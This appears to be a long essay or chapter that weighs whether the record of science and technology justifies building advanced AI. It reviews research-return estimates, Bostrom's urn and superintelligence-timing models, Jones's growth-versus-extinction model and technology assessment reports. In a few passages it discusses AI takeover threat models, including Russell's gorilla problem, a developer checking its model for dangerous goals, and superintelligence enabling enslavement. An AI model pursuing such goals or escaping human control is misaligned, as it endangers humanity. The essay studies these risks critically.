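Examples can mislead because few people write case studies of failed research. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, get round this by looking at a whole economy, where the spending includes the failures. Imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes with exactly the projects it would have done anyway. It saves one year's research spending, x, which is a fraction x/y of its income y. From then on it reaches every level of productivity a year late, so its income is permanently lower by one year's growth, g. A discount rate r, which expresses how much less people value money later than money now, turns that permanent loss into a single sum today, g/r. So

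benefit per dollar of research = (g / r) / (x / y)

For the United States, Jones and Summers assume growth of 1.8% a year, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of income. The benefit is then (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027, or about $13.30 for each dollar spent on research. They then change the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Benefit per dollar of research |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
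| Discount rate of 7% | $9.50 |
| Gains arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Gains arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| New equipment and buildings needed for growth count as a cost | $4.00 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |

Their conservative estimate is about $5 of benefit per dollar spent, and they think that better accounting for health or inflation could raise it to $10 or $20. Some growth may happen without this spending, for instance because workers get better at their jobs. If half of it did, the lowest figure in the table would still be $2.

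This is good evidence for the first premise if benefit is measured in money. But national income rises with sales of cigarettes as well as medicines, and the calculation subtracts only the cost of research and investment. It leaves out most of the harm that inventions do, and it cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

Jones and Summers also support the second premise. Satellite navigation depends on Einstein's general relativity, and biologists learned to copy genes with the help of bacteria from Yellowstone National Park. The original researchers could not have named these uses. Jones and Summers argue that because people are so bad at predicting which projects will succeed, the return on an extra project may not be very different from the average return on past ones. This reasoning is sound if the extra project is like a random pick from the same pool as the past projects.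 A developer who wants to build something because it would be unlike anything before it therefore cannot also use the average return on past projects to justify building it.

### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much basic research contributes to useful technology, and they reached opposite conclusions. The first study, the Department of Defense's Project Hindsight, examined 20 weapons systems, such as the Minuteman II missile, and identified what was new in each compared with an earlier one. Teams of scientists and engineers then traced each novelty back through 20 years of "events" in which somebody had a new idea and put it to engineering use. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* that the improvements came largely from many innovations working together, only 10% of which existed when engineers designed the earlier system. An early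 version of the findings concluded that recent research without a set purpose had contributed very little. The NSF and others expressed concern, and the department rewrote the passage.

The NSF then commissioned its own study, TRACES, from the Illinois Institute of Technology. It traced the events that led to five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic materials for computer memory, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. Some of these events dated back to the 1850s. The events for magnetic memory began with work on crystals in 1895 and ended with the first commercial use in the early 1950s. About 70% of all the events were "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge.

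The choice of time window explains much of the disagreement. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the research aimed at a particular application. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission, and a 20-year window like Hindsight's would keep 21 of them. It would keep between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were late development work. The non-mission share would then drop from 70% to between 41% and 53%. This is still far more than "very little", so the rest of the gap must come from how the teams chose cases and counted events.

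Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore compared the two projects in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). They point out that Hindsight studied improvements to existing weapons, while TRACES studied new civilian products. Comparing Minuteman I with Minuteman II leaves out any physics that engineers needed for both missiles, however important it was. Hindsight also counted an event only if it had an engineering application, whereas TRACES let each team decide which research was non-mission. Pirtle and Moore defend Hindsight's 20-year window because the number of events in its weapons fell off well before that limit, and they regard the two sets of findings as complementary. Basic research may matter much more for the first video recorder than for the tenth. Each agency's findings also supported its own budget.

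Neither study could have established that research tends to do good. Both began with successes and worked backwards, a method that could find basic research behind every useful invention even if 99% of basic research led nowhere. Both also measured contributions to innovation regardless of its purpose, and Hindsight's list included two nuclear warheads.

### Drawing from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom challenges the inference that future technologies will be beneficial because past ones were. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and, so far, no black one. Bostrom attributes this mainly to luck, because nobody can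 reliably tell which kind a technology is before inventing it, or uninvent it afterwards. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but if physics had allowed anyone to make one at home, scientists would have found that out only by doing the research.

An old rule of probability shows how much comfort to take from a run of good draws. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, supposed that an urn holds an unknown fraction p of good balls and that, before anyone draws, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n draws, all of them good, the chance that the next one is good is

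∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The chance of a bad draw is therefore 1 / (n + 2). After 198 good draws it is 1 in 200. If a good draw is worth 1 and a bad one costs 1,000, the expected value of the next draw (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, added up) is 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 1,000, or about −4. The next technology will almost certainly be good, and drawing it is still a bad bet. The argument's conclusion can be true, in other words, without justifying anyone in going ahead.

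The number 198 is arbitrary, but counting inventions more finely does not make the expected value positive. If we split every past invention into ten, there are 1,980 good draws, each worth a tenth as much, and the chance of a bad draw falls to 1 in 1,982. The sign of the expected value still depends roughly on whether all past inventions together did as much good as one bad draw would do harm. A technology that ended civilisation would remove the benefits of earlier technologies and prevent those of later ones, so on these assumptions the record can never be long enough to make the expected value positive.

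A better objection is to Laplace's starting assumption, which implies that the first invention ever made had a 50% chance of being disastrous. Nobody believes that about stone axes. Suppose we start instead from a chance of 1 in 1,000, held as firmly as if we had already seen 998 good draws. After the 198 real good draws, the chance is 1 in 1,198 and the expected value of the next draw is about +0.16. The expected value has gone from negative to positive because we changed the starting assumption. The record only lowered the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,198. So when disasters are rare, an optimist and a pessimist can look at the same history and both keep roughly the views they started with.

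The record also cannot include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have survived to record it. Survivors will therefore find no such technology in their past, whether such technologies are rare or common. Philosophers disagree about how large a correction this requires.

### Whether the draws are alike

Laplace's rule treats every draw as equally risky, but there are reasons to think later draws are more dangerous. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that new technologies act over ever larger areas, so misuse in any one country could harm the whole world. Von Neumann also doubted that people could pick out the harmless inventions, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought secrecy might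 hold back a dangerous technology for about five years.

However, societies also learn to protect themselves, and some beneficial technologies make dangerous ones less deadly. Clancy reviews economic models in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because a rich person gains less from another car than from another year of life. The rising share of research that goes to health reflects this trend. In one of these models, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, faster growth can make each year more dangerous but still lower the total risk, because society can afford proper protection sooner.

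Clancy's own model replaces these general considerations with numbers for one danger. He asks whether an additional year of science does enough good to outweigh the risk that it brings forward a "time of perils", in which small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. In the simplest version, a parent can delay the perils by one year, and cares about a child and a future grandchild whose lives are each worth U. During the extra year of peril the child has an added chance d of dying. If the child dies the grandchild is never born, so the year costs 2dU. The benefits of science arrive slowly and reach only the grandchild, whose life improves by a proportion x through higher income and y through better health. The two sides balance when

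d = (x + y) / 2

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. He values this extra income at 0.0025 units and a year of healthy life at 2 units, so x is about 0.125%. He estimates y at 0.261% from the past rise in life expectancy. The break-even risk is then about 0.2% a year, or 0.12% in his preferred, more detailed model.

Clancy takes his estimates of the actual risk from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. The superforecasters' answers imply an added risk of death of 0.0021% a year, and those of 14 biosecurity experts imply 0.0385%. The break-even level is about 57 times the first figure and three times the second, so the benefits of science exceed the harms on either estimate. In his preferred estimate, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns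 $50,000 a year. Most of the forecasts date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Clancy expects AI to make biological weapons easier to develop, so the gap between the experts' figure and the break-even level may have shrunk.

Including the risk of extinction changes the result. The experts' answers imply that the time of perils adds a 0.0228% chance of human extinction each year, and the superforecasters' answers imply 0.0002%. If the whole future is worth 100 years of the world's present welfare, one extra year at the experts' level of risk means an expected loss of about eight days of that welfare. If the future is worth 10,000 years, the expected loss is more than two years. Clancy finds that on the experts' figures, in one version of the model, speeding up science becomes a mistake once the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures,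 the future would have to be worth vastly more before speeding up science became a mistake. He leans towards the superforecasters, but the two informed groups disagree by more than a hundredfold, so the question remains open.

Clancy also addresses premise 3 in his model. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends no longer help predict what a policy will do, which implies an even chance that the record will stop being useful within about 34 years. He attributes 1.6 of the two percentage points to transformative AI. His model is one of the most careful defences of science from its record, but because he assumes that the record will stop being useful when advanced AI arrives, nobody can cite his favourable result as evidence that AI will be beneficial.

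### What AI should be compared with

Anyone who uses the record to make predictions about AI has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which to estimate the chance of a new outcome. AI fits several, and they lead to different estimates.

If AI is classed as a tool, the record is long and favourable. People have made thousands of kinds of tools, and most of the harm has been local and possible to correct. If AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions, there are perhaps two dozen cases, such as steam power and electricity. *AI as Normal Technology* puts AI in this class. The total effect of these technologies has been very good, though it often took decades to arrive, and British workers' wages lagged well behind output in the early Industrial Revolution. Applied mechanically, Laplace's rule would give a 1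 in 26 chance that the next one is a disaster, after 24 good outcomes. AI could also be put in classes with worse records, such as heavily promoted research fields, some of which never delivered what their supporters promised.

AGI might also be classed with new kinds of intelligent beings. The one clear case is the arrival of modern humans, which went well for humans and badly for many large animals and probably for the Neanderthals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the risk this suggests the gorilla problem. Gorillas now survive only if humans allow it, and people who build machines more capable than themselves might end up in the same position. A critic can reply that nobody designed humans to serve gorillas, whereas developers are trying to make AI serve people. That reply is fair, but it depends on developers managing to control the system's goals, so it is no longer an argument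 from the record.

AI resembles every candidate class in some way, so a list of similarities will not settle which one is right. It helps more to ask why past technologies turned out well. Buyers could refuse a bad product, and users could stop using it. When a product did harm in one place, people elsewhere had time to learn from it. Tools also had no aims of their own, so their makers never had to ask whether those aims were dangerous. These conditions mostly hold for an AI system that suggests code to a programmer, who can reject the suggestion. They may fail for a system that acts alone for long periods in many places at once, and Anthropic had to consider in its risk report whether Mythos Preview had dangerous goals. Present AI products and a future AGI may therefore belong in different classes, and good results from present products would then be weak evidence about AGI.

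Someone who is unsure which class a technology belongs to can divide their confidence between classes, but the least favourable class tends to contribute most of the overall risk. Suppose a person is 90% sure that AI is an ordinary technology with no chance of disaster, and 10% sure that it is a new kind of being with a 10% chance of disaster. The overall chance of disaster is 1%, twice the 1 in 200 that made the urn a bad bet.

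### An evolutionary challenge to general intelligence

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence has been a success over evolutionary time. This challenges an argument often made even by people who accept the comparison with humans, that since general intelligence gave us medicine and science, more of it should bring more such benefits. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have lasted some 450 million years, 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria have lasted for billions. When an asteroid killed off most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals with flexible diets, and brain size is not among the traits palaeontologists credit for their survival. Large brains may even be a liability. Klotz cites research in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction because they have longer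 pregnancies and smaller litters.

Klotz's main argument, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. Humans needed roughly 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks the danger is inherent in the ability, since reasoning powerful enough to change the environment can do so in ways that nobody predicts. The same would be true of an AGI that faithfully pursued human goals, so alignment would not remove the danger. He wants developers to carry the burden of proof but doesn't call for a ban.

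Some of this evidence compares unlike things. Humans are a single species, but horseshoe crabs are a group of species, and those alive 450 million years ago died out long ago. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so humanity's 300,000 years are unremarkable. The mass extinctions are weak evidence about general intelligence because no animal had it at the time. Cyanobacteria are a poor example of a safe strategy because they filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them. Some geologists think this set off an ice age that nearly covered the planet. Survival is also an odd measure of benefit, since people care about health, knowledge and each other too. Klotz accepts this last point and limits his claim to survival.

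The best reply to the paradox itself is that intelligence removes dangers as well as creating them. Humans have eradicated smallpox, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit. A more intelligent civilisation might pass through a dangerous period and come out safer, much as in Aschenbrenner's model. But in *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6, and the part that comes from natural causes such as asteroids at about 1 in 10,000. If he is even roughly right, human intelligence has so far created far more danger to our survival than it has removed. We cannot yet tell whether more intelligence would reverse this, because our own history covers only one species over 300,000 years.

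## Putting numbers on benefits that are not yet known

A cost-benefit analysis needs a figure for every benefit, including those that nobody can yet describe. Writers on AI have mostly dealt with this by assuming a size for the unknown benefit, for example how much it would speed up growth or lengthen lives, and then working out how much risk it would justify. Economists who study particle physics have mostly left the unknown benefit out and checked whether the measurable ones already exceed the costs.

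### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it brings a chance δ of ending humanity. Society has to choose how many years to run it. The answer depends on how much people gain from becoming richer, which Jones describes with a standard utility function:

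u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is what a person consumes in a year, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and utility rises without limit as people get richer. If γ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people get.

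One more year of AI is worth having if the growth it brings, g, is greater than δ × v(c), where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now roughly 6. As they get richer, v rises because a year of life is worth more to them and extra money matters less.

If δ is 1%, society should run the AI until v reaches 10. When γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and humanity has taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, people end up 57% richer, and the total risk is 4%. If δ is 2%, society should stop once v reaches 5, but v is already 6, so it should never start. Jones writes that he made up both values of δ, yet when γ is 1, switching from one to the other changes the recommendation from 40 years of AI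 to none.

Jones's second model avoids δ by asking for the largest one-time risk that would be worth taking. With γ at 2 and present consumption set to 1, total welfare is

W = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is the discount rate, after allowing for births. Without AI, m is 1% and g is 2%, which makes W 325. Growth of 10% raises it to about 342. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival times 342 equals 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, W rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%.

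| What AI brings if it succeeds | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth raises the risk that 10% growth would justify by only about two percentage points, but halving the death rate raises it by 24. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so longer lives do not lose value the way extra consumption does. On these figures, the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medical progress. Jones thinks an AI that could speed up growth that much would surely reduce mortality too, and he points to AI's current use in drug discovery. That is a reason to expect some improvement, but the halving is an assumption.

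Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if they halve. The rise is partly due to his fixed birth rate, which means that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He argues that this assumption is not essential, and gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, which makes the acceptable risk 50%. That is still very high, but far enough below 91% to show that the assumption about population matters.

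### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom used his urn of inventions to argue for caution, but has since used similar reasoning to argue for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether people now alive would live longer if someone built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Going without superintelligence is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day.

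His simplest model has three inputs. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, L₁ the number they would have after a successful launch, and p the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching now then gives an average of (1 − p) × L₁ years, since those who die at once get none. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀ / L₁

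He estimates L₀ by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounding the result to 40. For L₁, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live an average of about 1 / 0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400 years. The highest acceptable p is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

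If success added only 20 years, L₁ would be 60 and the highest acceptable p would fall to 33%. Bostrom gives this case too, and calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The figure is conservative only if we assume that a superintelligence would cure ageing and that everyone would get the treatment. The acceptable risk depends mostly on that outcome, which nobody has any data about. If a superintelligence that spares humanity had a one in ten chance of achieving it, and otherwise left people with 40 years, the average after success would be 176 years and the acceptable risk would be 77%. With a one in a hundred chance, the acceptable risk would be 25%.

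Bostrom's fuller models let people wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting a year costs a 1-in-40 chance of dying before the launch. In return, the launch becomes less dangerous and people get one more year of ordinary life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success (1/40 and 1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, the two sides balance when the risk has fallen to

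p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies. Waiting until then raises average life expectancy from 700 years to 774. If life expectancy after a successful launch is 60 years instead of 1,400, the same formula gives a best delay of about 30 years and a remaining risk of 11%. The assumed benefit therefore affects when to launch as well as whether to launch.

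Bostrom's other additions change the results less than one might expect. When he discounts future years by 3% a year, the delay in the nine-year example grows to about 15 years. He also allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer. Using a figure from health economics for this effect, he values a life 35 times as long at only about 14 times as much, but this lowers the 97% in the simple condition just to 93%. Better quality of life after success favours an earlier launch. So does giving extra weight to people who are badly off, since they have less to lose and the old and sick cannot wait.

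He then divides the wait into the years before anyone can build the system and a pause between building it and putting it into wide use. Safety research should go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use.

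Nobody can check such results against events, so mistakes in them are hard to notice. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. Nine months later, Houlden reported that an error in the code had produced wrong answers about when to pause. For some settings, the corrected code gave pausing as the answer.

### What Bostrom's critics say

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that living people also care about future generations, and that Bostrom's earlier work did much to encourage this concern. Häggström fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as advice, while Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has told readers with similar complaints that he does not endorse the view all things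 considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones.

That last point is true, but a society that gives most weight to people alive today could still reach a different answer from Bostrom's. One commenter modified the model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example above, this assumption lengthens the wait from nine years to about 22 and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

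Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that p can also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. The model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second proposal monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Jones admits that his own model has the same feature. Bostrom replied that he used the 97% figure only to describe when life expectancy would rise, not to claim that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people at random differently from letting technology advance. These replies are fair, but they also mean that the formula alone is not enough to make a decision.

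Häggström also complains that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The omission stands out beside the surgery comparison, because a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. Under Bostrom's own formula, people could disagree widely about when to launch. If safety improves by 5% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years would do best to launch at a risk of 66%, while someone who expects another sixty would wait until the risk had fallen to 23%. Averaging over the two people does not settle who may decide for both. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

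Some commenters thought Bostrom had exaggerated the benefit of superintelligence by giving too little weight to the alternatives. People might live much longer through ordinary medical research or narrower AI, or have their brains preserved until medicine improves. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait, and he models a sharp fall in deaths before launch, but he does not estimate how likely that fall is. Others pointed out that death is the worst outcome in the model, although a superintelligence could help a few powerful people enslave everyone else. Accounting for that possibility would lower the acceptable risk, possibly by a lot.

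Bostrom is right that delay has victims too, and many arguments for stopping AI leave them out. But he assumes the huge benefit of 1,400 years, and the 97% follows from it. A developer therefore cannot cite the 97% as evidence that superintelligence would be beneficial.

### Counting only what can be measured

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash particles together, is hard to assess by cost-benefit analysis because nobody knows what its discoveries will be used for. In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) estimated the collider's value by leaving those uses out. They added up costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025, plus some later benefits, discounting most of them to 2013 euros at 3% a year.

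Florio and colleagues put the cost at €13.5 billion. They left out the scientists' salaries because they assumed that the papers these scientists write are worth exactly what they cost to produce. They then asked who else benefits.

| Benefit | Value, € billion | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.5 | Higher pay over a 40-year career for some 36,800 students and young researchers |
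| Technology | 5.3 | Suppliers' extra profits from other customers, and savings for users of free software |
| Knowledge for its own sake | 3.2 | What people say they would pay for discoveries with no known use |
| Culture | 2.1 | Time and money that people spend on visits, news and websites |
| Papers by other scientists | 0.3 | Mainly the cost of the time they spend writing them |
| Total | 16.4 | |

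To get the training figure, for instance, Florio and colleagues asked 384 current and former students how much working at the collider had raised, or would raise, their pay. Those already in jobs said 9.3% on average. Florio and colleagues added 2.5 percentage points because some students move into better-paid industries, and applied the total to American salaries.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so they gave each of 19 quantities a range of possible values and drew from the ranges at random 10,000 times. Benefits exceeded costs in about 90% of the draws, and the average net benefit was €2.9 billion. That is a benefit of about €1.20 for each euro spent, far less than the average return that Jones and Summers estimated for research as a whole. A lower figure is to be expected, because the analysis gives no value to the discoveries' practical uses.

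The 90% figure accounts for uncertainty within the chosen ranges, but not for doubts about what to include in the total. The value of knowledge for its own sake is larger than the whole surplus, so without it the total benefit falls to €13.2 billion, slightly less than the cost. The estimate of this value comes from interviews with 1,027 university students in four countries, who could choose to contribute nothing, 50 cents, €1 or €2 a year for thirty years. Florio and colleagues applied the answers to graduates in the countries that fund the laboratory, with an addition for other countries. They cautiously assumed that people without degrees would pay nothing, but the students did not have to pay the amounts they chose, so their answers may overstate what they would actually contribute.

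Another €2.8 billion comes from GEANT4, a free program that simulates how particles pass through matter. Florio and colleagues value it by the amount that about fifty research centres, space agencies and firms would otherwise have spent on developing something similar. Some of these organisations might have shared the work or gone without, which would make the saving smaller.

Florio and colleagues say that nobody can tell in advance what use society will have for the Higgs boson, the particle that physicists found at the collider in 2012. They assume that the value of such future uses is "non-negative" and set it to zero. Because they expect the true value to be higher, they regard their total as an underestimate. Their approach has an advantage over Jones and Bostrom's, since nobody has to guess what a discovery will lead to. If the measured benefits exceed the costs, the project is worthwhile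 even if the physics never has a practical use.

The analysis sets unknown benefits to zero, which makes its estimate cautious, but it also leaves out unknown harms, which has the opposite effect. According to a footnote, damage to others is either negligible, since most of the machine lies about a hundred metres underground, or unpredictable, as with major accidents. The analysis also omits the cost of dismantling the machine. Its estimate is therefore a lower bound on the net benefit only if future harms turn out no larger than future gains.

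The method is also harder to use when the technology's capabilities are unknown. In *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology*, Florio, Bastianin and Castelnovo (2018) ask what a new and cheaper kind of accelerator would be worth. Their method includes a term for harm to others, such as pollution, but they have to assume what the breakthrough will do, because they propose to value it by forecasting worldwide demand for accelerators and writing scenarios of how the technology might change. For an existing cancer centre that treats patients with particle beams, by contrast, 97% of the estimated benefit is health, which doctors can measure.

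### What people would want for giving up chatbots

Economists have begun to measure the benefits of AI that people already use. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They offered each person one randomly chosen sum, from $1 to $500, to give up ChatGPT and all similar tools for a month. They used the share who refused each sum to estimate the consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

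The average value per user was $124.50 a month. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 115 million adult users gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

The typical user benefits much less than the average suggests. In March, half of users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month. If everyone valued them at that level, the yearly total would be around $16 billion. Another 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts them at $500 each, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that these users may value the tools at more than $500, but some may have refused because the offer was hypothetical.

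These figures are good evidence that many Americans benefit from present AI products. They cover some of what a regulator needs to know, because they concern a named group and compare having the tools with going a month without them. However, the survey asks each person about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot may want a large sum to stop using it, even if the whole class would prefer that nobody had started. Adding up the students' answers would then overstate what the class gains from the chatbot.

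Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their study "not a full welfare analysis". They leave out companies' profits and wider effects such as digital addiction, lost expertise and changes in the pace of science. Some of those effects may be good, so the total could be too low or too high.

### When a floor is enough

If we accept $172 billion a year as a minimum for the benefit, the net benefit is at least that amount minus the harm. If we know that the harm is below $50 billion, we can conclude that the technology does more good than harm, without knowing anything about its future uses. If we know nothing about the harm, the net benefit could be any amount, positive or negative. Raising the minimum to $183 billion, or adding profits to it, does not change this.

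A lower bound on the benefits is therefore useful only together with an upper bound on the harms, which has to come from evidence outside the cost-benefit analysis. For the collider, that evidence comes from physics. Cosmic rays with more energy than the machine can produce have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, which gives a reason to ignore the worst accidents people imagined. There is no comparable natural record for advanced AI.

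Jones values an American life at around $10 million, a common figure in economics for small risks of death. At that value, the measured consumer surplus of $172 billion is equivalent to about 17,200 lives. The United States has roughly 340 million people, so a yearly chance of about 1 in 20,000 that AI kills all of them would cancel the whole surplus. Present chatbots may well be safer than that. But a developer who cites consumer surplus to justify building a much more capable system would need evidence that the new system's risk is low enough for its own benefits to outweigh. Asking users how much money they would accept to give up the old system cannot provide that evidence.

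## How technology assessment bodies judge uncertain futures

Parliaments vote on AI budgets and laws before anyone can say how much harm AI could do. Many take advice from offices that specialise in technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects. For more than fifty years, these offices have advised on technologies that barely existed at the time, and they seldom say whether a technology will do more good than harm.

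### Options in place of verdicts

The US Congress founded the first technology assessment body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Armin Grunwald, who has headed the German parliament's equivalent since 2002, writes in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* that early assessors expected to predict new technologies and their consequences so that society could adapt to them. Since the 1980s, most assessors have assumed that people can still influence what a technology becomes, so they describe the choices available.

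The American office also had a political reason to avoid verdicts. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and recommending what Congress should do would have offended one party. Congress still closed the office in 1995, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, now writes technology assessments. Germany's Bundestag has had an assessment office, TAB, since 1990, and the European Parliament has a panel called STOA.

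According to the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), technology assessment usually gives parliaments a set of policy options on matters such as regulation, public funding and infrastructure, with an account of what might follow from each. TAB's work for 2024 and 2025 included long studies of consequences, shorter studies of topical questions and regular scans for new developments (TAB, 2026).

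In STOA's (2025) account of generative AI, optimists expect more data, more computing power and added checks to make the models accurate. Pessimists reply that progress on accuracy is slowing, and take this as a sign that the approach is near its limits. Later events have weakened that inference. Within about six months of publication, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and an AI system had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, although neither event shows that everyday answers have become reliable.

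An assessment that gives no verdict is still not neutral, because someone has to decide which effects deserve study. Grunwald argued in 1999 that technology assessment tends towards a "normative deficit", in which assessors present their work as purely descriptive and never defend the values behind it.

### What GAO told Congress about generative AI

GAO prepared *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from November 2023 to April 2025. Members of Congress had asked for an assessment of generative AI's effects, "particularly its risks", so the request emphasized risks over benefits. GAO divided it into three questions: how the technology affects the environment, how it affects people, and what policymakers could do to increase the benefits or reduce the harm.

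The main obstacle to assessing generative AI's environmental effects was missing data. Developers generally do not report how much energy and water their models use, and most published estimates covered only the energy needed for training. *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the five headings under which GAO grouped the dangers to people: unsafe systems, lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and lack of accountability.

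GAO described present uses, such as answering customers' questions and summarising documents, rather than trying to list what future models would be able to do. It chose headings broad enough to cover skills that nobody had yet seen. "Cybersecurity concerns", for instance, covers the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a year later. But readers can't tell from such a broad heading how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. GAO admitted that it could say little definite because the technology changes quickly and developers keep some key technical details private.

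A law could address the secrecy by requiring developers to disclose more, but it could do much less about the speed of development. While GAO's project was under way, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Even an assessor with full access to the older models would have had to start again on the new one.

GAO called the benefits and risks of generative AI "unclear" and said that estimates of its effects vary widely because data are lacking. Its policy options included better reporting by developers, wider use of existing risk management frameworks, shared standards, and leaving policy unchanged. It also noted drawbacks, such as the time and money needed to get many public and private organisations to agree. The report supports neither a developer's claim of benefit nor an opponent's claim of harm, but legislators can use it to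 identify missing data they could demand.

### What makes a statement about the future valid

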